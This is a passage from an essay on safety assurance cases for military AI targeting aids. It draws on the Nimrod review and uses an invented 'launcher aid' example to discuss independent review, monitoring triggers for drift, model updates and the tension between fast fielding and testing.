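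The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write such cases themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Review can still be independent if different people write and review the case. The launcher aid's analysts should help write the case because they know what happens on a night shift, and somebody with no stake in the project should then look for flaws in the case.

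*Assurance 2.0* notes that outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias but usually come in towards the end. Hawkins suggests that they could come in after any round of development. For claims about people, the best time is before the trial. A reviewer who sees the plan can ask the team to include a night shift, which might add a few days. If the reviewer asked after the trial, the team would have to run it again.

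### How a reviewer attacks a claim about people

Suppose the launcher aid's team reports that ten analysts accepted 18 of 300 wrong flags, or 6%, which is just enough to support its limit of 13%. A reviewer should ask for the raw data, the analysts' experience, the pace of the trial and the list of planted errors. Any of these could undermine the claim, as the following invented examples show.

The raw data might contain an eleventh analyst, whom the team excluded as "unrepresentative" because that analyst had accepted 15 of 30 wrong flags. Including them would raise the total to 33 of 330, or 10%, which is too close to the limit for such a small trial. The team may have had a good reason for the exclusion, such as illness, but it should have decided before the trial which reasons would count.

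Experience matters if the trial used people with eight years in the job and half the night shift has less than a year. The reviewer could ask for the results of the two least experienced participants. If they accepted 9 of the 60 wrong flags they saw (15%), that would justify a trial with more newcomers, though it would not prove that newcomers exceed the limit.

To check the tempo, the reviewer should compare the time per flag in the trial with the logs from a busy night. An average of two minutes isn't enough, because analysts might have spent four minutes on each of the first flags and rushed the rest.

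The planted errors could be the weakest part of the case. Suppose 240 of the 300 planted wrong flags were obvious mistakes, such as buses, and 60 were netted trucks. Analysts accepted 3 of the obvious mistakes and 15 of the trucks. In service, the aid's 38 wrong flags per 1,000 vehicles include 20 obvious mistakes and 18 netted trucks. At the same acceptance rates, analysts would accept nearly 5 of the 38, or about 12.5%. That is roughly twice the 6% in the team's report, even though every number in the report was correct.

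A reviewer should also visit the place where the system is used. In his speech, Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. By talking to two analysts for half an hour without their supervisor, a reviewer might learn, for example, that nobody opens the radar image after midnight.

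The search for objections, or "defeaters", needs some structure. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without it, the search depends too much on who is reviewing. Gohar and colleagues want reviewers to record the source of each defeater and every part of the case it affects. The excluded analyst, for instance, affects the operator claim, and also the commander claim if the exercise for commanders used nominations from the same trial.

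*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has either dismissed each defeater (an objection to the case) or accepted it as a residual doubt. This rule is demanding, but it would have kept the Nimrod case from being declared complete with 40% of its hazards still open. A team short of time can start with the defeaters that would change the risk owner's decision.

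### What secrecy does to review

A reviewer of the analysts' trial needs a security clearance, knowledge of human factors and no stake in the project. As an invented example, suppose a country has 200 specialists who could judge such a trial. If 30 have the clearance, and 24 of those work for the supplier or the project team, only six could review it independently. Those six may well have trained together and overlook the same problems.

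The information a reviewer most needs, such as the analysts' trouble with netted fuel trucks, can also be the most useful to an enemy. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a post from a British AI security laboratory, describes it as difficult for developers to explain a model's training data, assumptions and limitations without exposing secrets.

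Secrecy doesn't have to exclude outsiders completely. The team could publish how it ran the trial but withhold the error rates. An outside expert could still notice that all the participants were rested volunteers. The team could also repeat the trial with old or civilian images and let outsiders examine everything, although the results might not carry over to the secret version. For the real data, a cleared reviewer from another service or an allied country is probably more independent than one of the team's close colleagues.

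The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives American defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, with publication "where appropriate". If they publish any part of these methods, outsiders will be able to criticise it.

Classification can also keep the case from the people it describes. If the launcher aid's case is classified above its analysts' clearance, they will know as little about it as the Kinloss crews did about theirs, and will have no way to report that one of its claims is false. An unclassified page listing what the case expects analysts to do would solve most of this problem.

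### What makes a valid case lapse

An assurance case that was sound at approval can become false without any accident occurring. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes "practical drift", where performance improves and nobody is harmed even though parts of the safety argument no longer hold. For example, analysts who stop opening the radar image will clear their queue faster. This may please their commander, and it could be months before a mistake that the radar would have revealed gets through.

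Engineers therefore monitor the claims as well as the accidents. A safety performance indicator is a measurement that can show that a claim has stopped being true. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the UL 4600 standard requires such indicators for autonomous systems. Claims about people can be monitored in the same way. The thresholds in this table are invented, and a real team would set its own from its trial results.

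| What changes | Trigger | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More than a tenth of the new version's mistakes are on images the old version got right | A trial with analysts that includes the new mistakes |
| Crew | A quarter of any shift has not passed the test used in the trial | Test newcomers before they work alone; repeat the trial if they do worse |
| Skill | Scores on images without the aid fall by ten percentage points | Refresher training, then a trial with and without the aid |
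| Rules of engagement | The new rules change the decision on more than 5 of 100 past targets | A full-speed exercise for commanders under the new rules |
| Tempo | In any hour, more than a tenth of flags get less than the two minutes tested | A trial at the new pace, or a limit on the pace |
| Enemy | One kind of vehicle doubles its share of wrong flags, or strike assessments find decoys | New images for the model and the analysts |
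| Habits | Analysts reject fewer flags, and the model's error rate does not explain it | A recheck of recent flags, then a trial if analysts have become careless |

The last trigger needs some arithmetic, because analysts should reject fewer flags when the model improves. The expected share of rejected flags is:

share rejected = e × (1 − w) + (1 − e) × r

Here, e is the share of flags that are wrong, w is the share of wrong flags that analysts accept, and r is the share of true flags that they reject. For the launcher aid, 38 of 83 flags are wrong, so e is 46%. With w at 13% and r at 5%, analysts should reject about 43% of all flags.

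Suppose the figure falls to 28%. If the developer has cut wrong flags from 38 to 18 per 1,000 vehicles, the formula predicts this fall, and the analysts are working as well as before. If the model hasn't changed, analysts must be accepting about 44% of wrong flags. A specialist could tell the two cases apart by rechecking 100 flags chosen at random. About 29 would be wrong in the first case and 46 in the second. The specialist may need later or sharper images to be sure what each vehicle was.

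If the organisation judges analysts by how many flags they reject, they will soon find out and may start rejecting correct flags to look careful. The unit should use the number of rejections to decide when to test, and leave it out of performance reviews. Haddon-Cave's review recommended a "just culture" and a "reporting culture" for similar reasons, since people who fear punishment won't admit that they have been accepting flags without checking them properly.

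### Updates that make the team worse

A better model can make a human-AI team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective. For each object, they could accept an AI's recommendation or take a small penalty to get the right answer. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

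After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Players did better when the update introduced no new mistakes. When it did, they scored lower than they would have without the update, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes. They recovered with practice, but the game told them after every round whether they had been right. Without such feedback, analysts using the launcher aid might go on trusting it where it is wrong for much longer.

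Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. This score can be misleading for an accurate model. Suppose the old launcher aid gets 957 of 1,000 vehicles right and the new one gets 970 right, including 937 that the old one also got right (invented figures). The compatibility score is 98%, but 20 of the new version's 30 mistakes are ones that analysts have never seen. The trigger in the table uses the share of mistakes that are new, here two-thirds, because those are the mistakes analysts have to catch.

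Telling analysts about an update is sensible but doesn't replace a test. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a model after an update made it worse, and another in which just announcing an update helped repair trust after failures. Neither result shows that users learn where the new mistakes are.

The White House memorandum may make unannounced updates less common, because it directs agencies to ensure that companies cannot materially modify AI systems the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

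### Changes in the crew, the tempo and the enemy

If analysts stay in a post for two years and arrive at different times, about half of those in the trial will have left a year later. Their replacements may be just as good, and a short test before they work alone would check this. Skill fade is harder to notice because the same people are still in post. An analyst who has spent a year reviewing boxes may have become worse at finding launchers without them.

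A monthly test of 20 images without the aid would reveal skill fade across a team but not in one person. One analyst's drop from 18 to 15 could easily be chance, but a combined drop from 180 to 150 out of 200 across ten analysts almost certainly isn't.

Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may attack, can change overnight. The model and the analysts may stay the same, but a commander who needed two sources for a strike might now need only one. Staff can measure the effect by applying the new rules to 100 past targets and counting the decisions that change. Even a few changed decisions could matter if they all involve targets near homes.

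Average tempo is a poor guide here too. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report 13,000 strikes over 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's total. They also cite a book on Project Maven for a later capability of 5,000 targets in a single day. Evidence that crews could check 340 targets a day would not support a claim that they could check the first day's total, let alone 5,000. Haddon-Cave also included tempo among the seven factors he blamed for the loss of XV230, because the Nimrods had been used increasingly heavily since the late 1990s.

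The hardest change to detect is an enemy adaptation that works. If analysts accept every new decoy, the share of rejected flags may not change, and nobody in the unit will know anything is wrong. The trigger has to come from outside the unit, for example from staff who examine what a strike hit. They should check a random sample of strikes, not only those that drew complaints.

When a trigger occurs, the organisation can keep the case. Hawkins recommends assessing which claims are affected, and says the organisation may have to restrict or halt use in the meantime. For the launcher aid, a second analyst could check every flag until the retest is complete.

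If the unit checks all seven triggers monthly and each has a 5% chance of going off when nothing has changed, it will get at least one false alarm in three or four months of the year. Running a full trial each time would be wasteful, and staff would soon ignore the triggers. It is better to start with a quick check, such as the sample of 100 flags, and run a trial only if that confirms the problem.

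Teams also have to decide how to combine old and new evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an earlier approach in which counts from service gradually update the probabilities in the case. This is efficient when conditions are stable but could hide a sudden change. Suppose the original trial counts as 77 independent decisions with 6% of wrong flags accepted, and checks in service then find that analysts accepted 8 of 40 (20%). Pooling the two gives about 11%, which is below the limit of 13%. But if the analysts now work differently, the 6% is out of date, and the team should give it much less weight.

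### Can retesting fit into 30 days?

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) tells its AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release". This target is to be a "primary procurement criterion", so suppliers will compete to meet it. The arrangements must make deployment within 30 days possible, but the strategy doesn't order every unit to use every new model in that time.

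Kane and Chaudhry describe the target as a requirement and say that the June White House memorandum also mandates deployment within a month. The memorandum's public text contains no such deadline. It calls for models to be available "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes. It also provides for a classified annex, which could contain the deadline.

The launcher aid's image-recognition model is probably not covered, since its developer built it for one purpose and never released it to the public. A commercial language model that summarises the evidence for each nomination would be. Suppose one summary in ten contains a serious mistake, and the team wants to show that analysts accept no more than 13% of the wrong ones. Ten analysts would each have to read 300 summaries to see 30 wrong ones. At two minutes per summary, that takes ten hours each. An invented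 schedule might look like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Security staff install the model, and testers run it on stored cases with known answers |
| 6–8 | Testers identify its mistakes and compare them with the old model's |
| 9–14 | Ten analysts review summaries on day and night shifts |
| 15–17 | Commanders take part in an exercise using the summaries that analysts passed |
| 18–22 | An independent reviewer examines the raw data |
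| 23–24 | The risk owner decides whether to allow limited use |
| 25–30 | One unit uses the model, with a second analyst checking |

This is feasible only if the stored cases, ethics approval, cleared reviewer and analysts are ready before the model comes out. A team that recruits participants after the release will probably miss the target. Even the full schedule can't show what analysts will do after six months of mostly correct summaries, so the risk owner could approve the model only provisionally.

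The number of models adds to the work. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May the department increased the number of suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a new model every three months, a single use would require 32 retests a year. At 100 analyst-hours each, they would take 3,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. That is manageable for one use, but 50 uses would need about 100 people. The department would have to choose which uses justify a trial, and could skip models that offer little improvement.

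### Speed against assurance

The argument for fielding quickly is that an enemy won't wait for trials to finish. The Department of War's strategy describes military AI as a race and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. The strategy offers no figures to support its comparison of risks, but delay does carry risk. Suppose the launcher aid's users survey 10,000 vehicles a month, 500 of which are launchers, and a new version flags 470 of the launchers instead of 450. If analysts accept 95% of the correct flags, they would nominate about 19 fewer launchers during a month's delay, and some of those missed might fire.

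Fielding the update untested could be worse. If it makes the same number of wrong flags but of an unfamiliar kind, analysts might accept 40% of them instead of 13%. With 380 wrong flags a month, wrong nominations would rise from about 49 to 152. Nobody can tell without a test whether the update will have this effect or just find more launchers.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing is self-defeating, because operators will bypass a model when nobody has established how it fails. They also worry that operators will defer to it too readily. Both could happen, in different units or at different times, but they give no data on how often either does. More concretely, they note that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even after removing many of the rules that were supposedly slowing it down.

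Staged fielding reduces the losses that come with checking an update. The new version can run unseen beside the old one from the first day, so testers can list its new mistakes without exposing anyone to them. One unit in ten then starts using it. In the example above, that unit would find about 2 extra launchers in the month, while the other nine would miss about 17 that the new version would have found. If the update turned out badly, there would be about 10 extra wrong nominations instead of about 100. A commander who is losing aircraft to launchers might reasonably want a faster rollout, and the risk owner could agree to it after considering these figures.

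In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026) similarly recommends monitoring in service and controlled tests of each update before the system returns to the field. He works for a company that sells software-testing tools, and he gives no measurements of how much time or money this saves. The approach is plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that it would let a military unit meet a 30-day target.

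There is slightly better evidence that developers can make old test results last longer. Bansal and colleagues retrained simple models for predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, with an extra penalty for mistakes the earlier version had not made. Developers could often make an update more compatible with the earlier version without losing much accuracy, although high compatibility eventually reduced accuracy more. If the launcher aid's mistakes stay familiar after an update, the last trial with analysts remains relevant and a smaller new trial may be enough. The result may not hold for today's much larger models.

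Sharing data would also help. The White House memorandum orders joint exchanges of AI data and models across the national security agencies, and plans a test range if Congress funds it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, not trading one for the other. The exchanges would better support claims about human performance if they included results from trials with crews. A second unit could then reuse the first unit's images and list of mistakes, and test only whether its own analysts do as well.

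A case that takes longer to prepare is not necessarily more thorough. BAE worked on the Nimrod case for four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds, but the fatal hazard was still open when it handed the case over. A reviewer with ten pages and the raw data from last week's trial could do more for the launcher aid in an afternoon than a long case like that.
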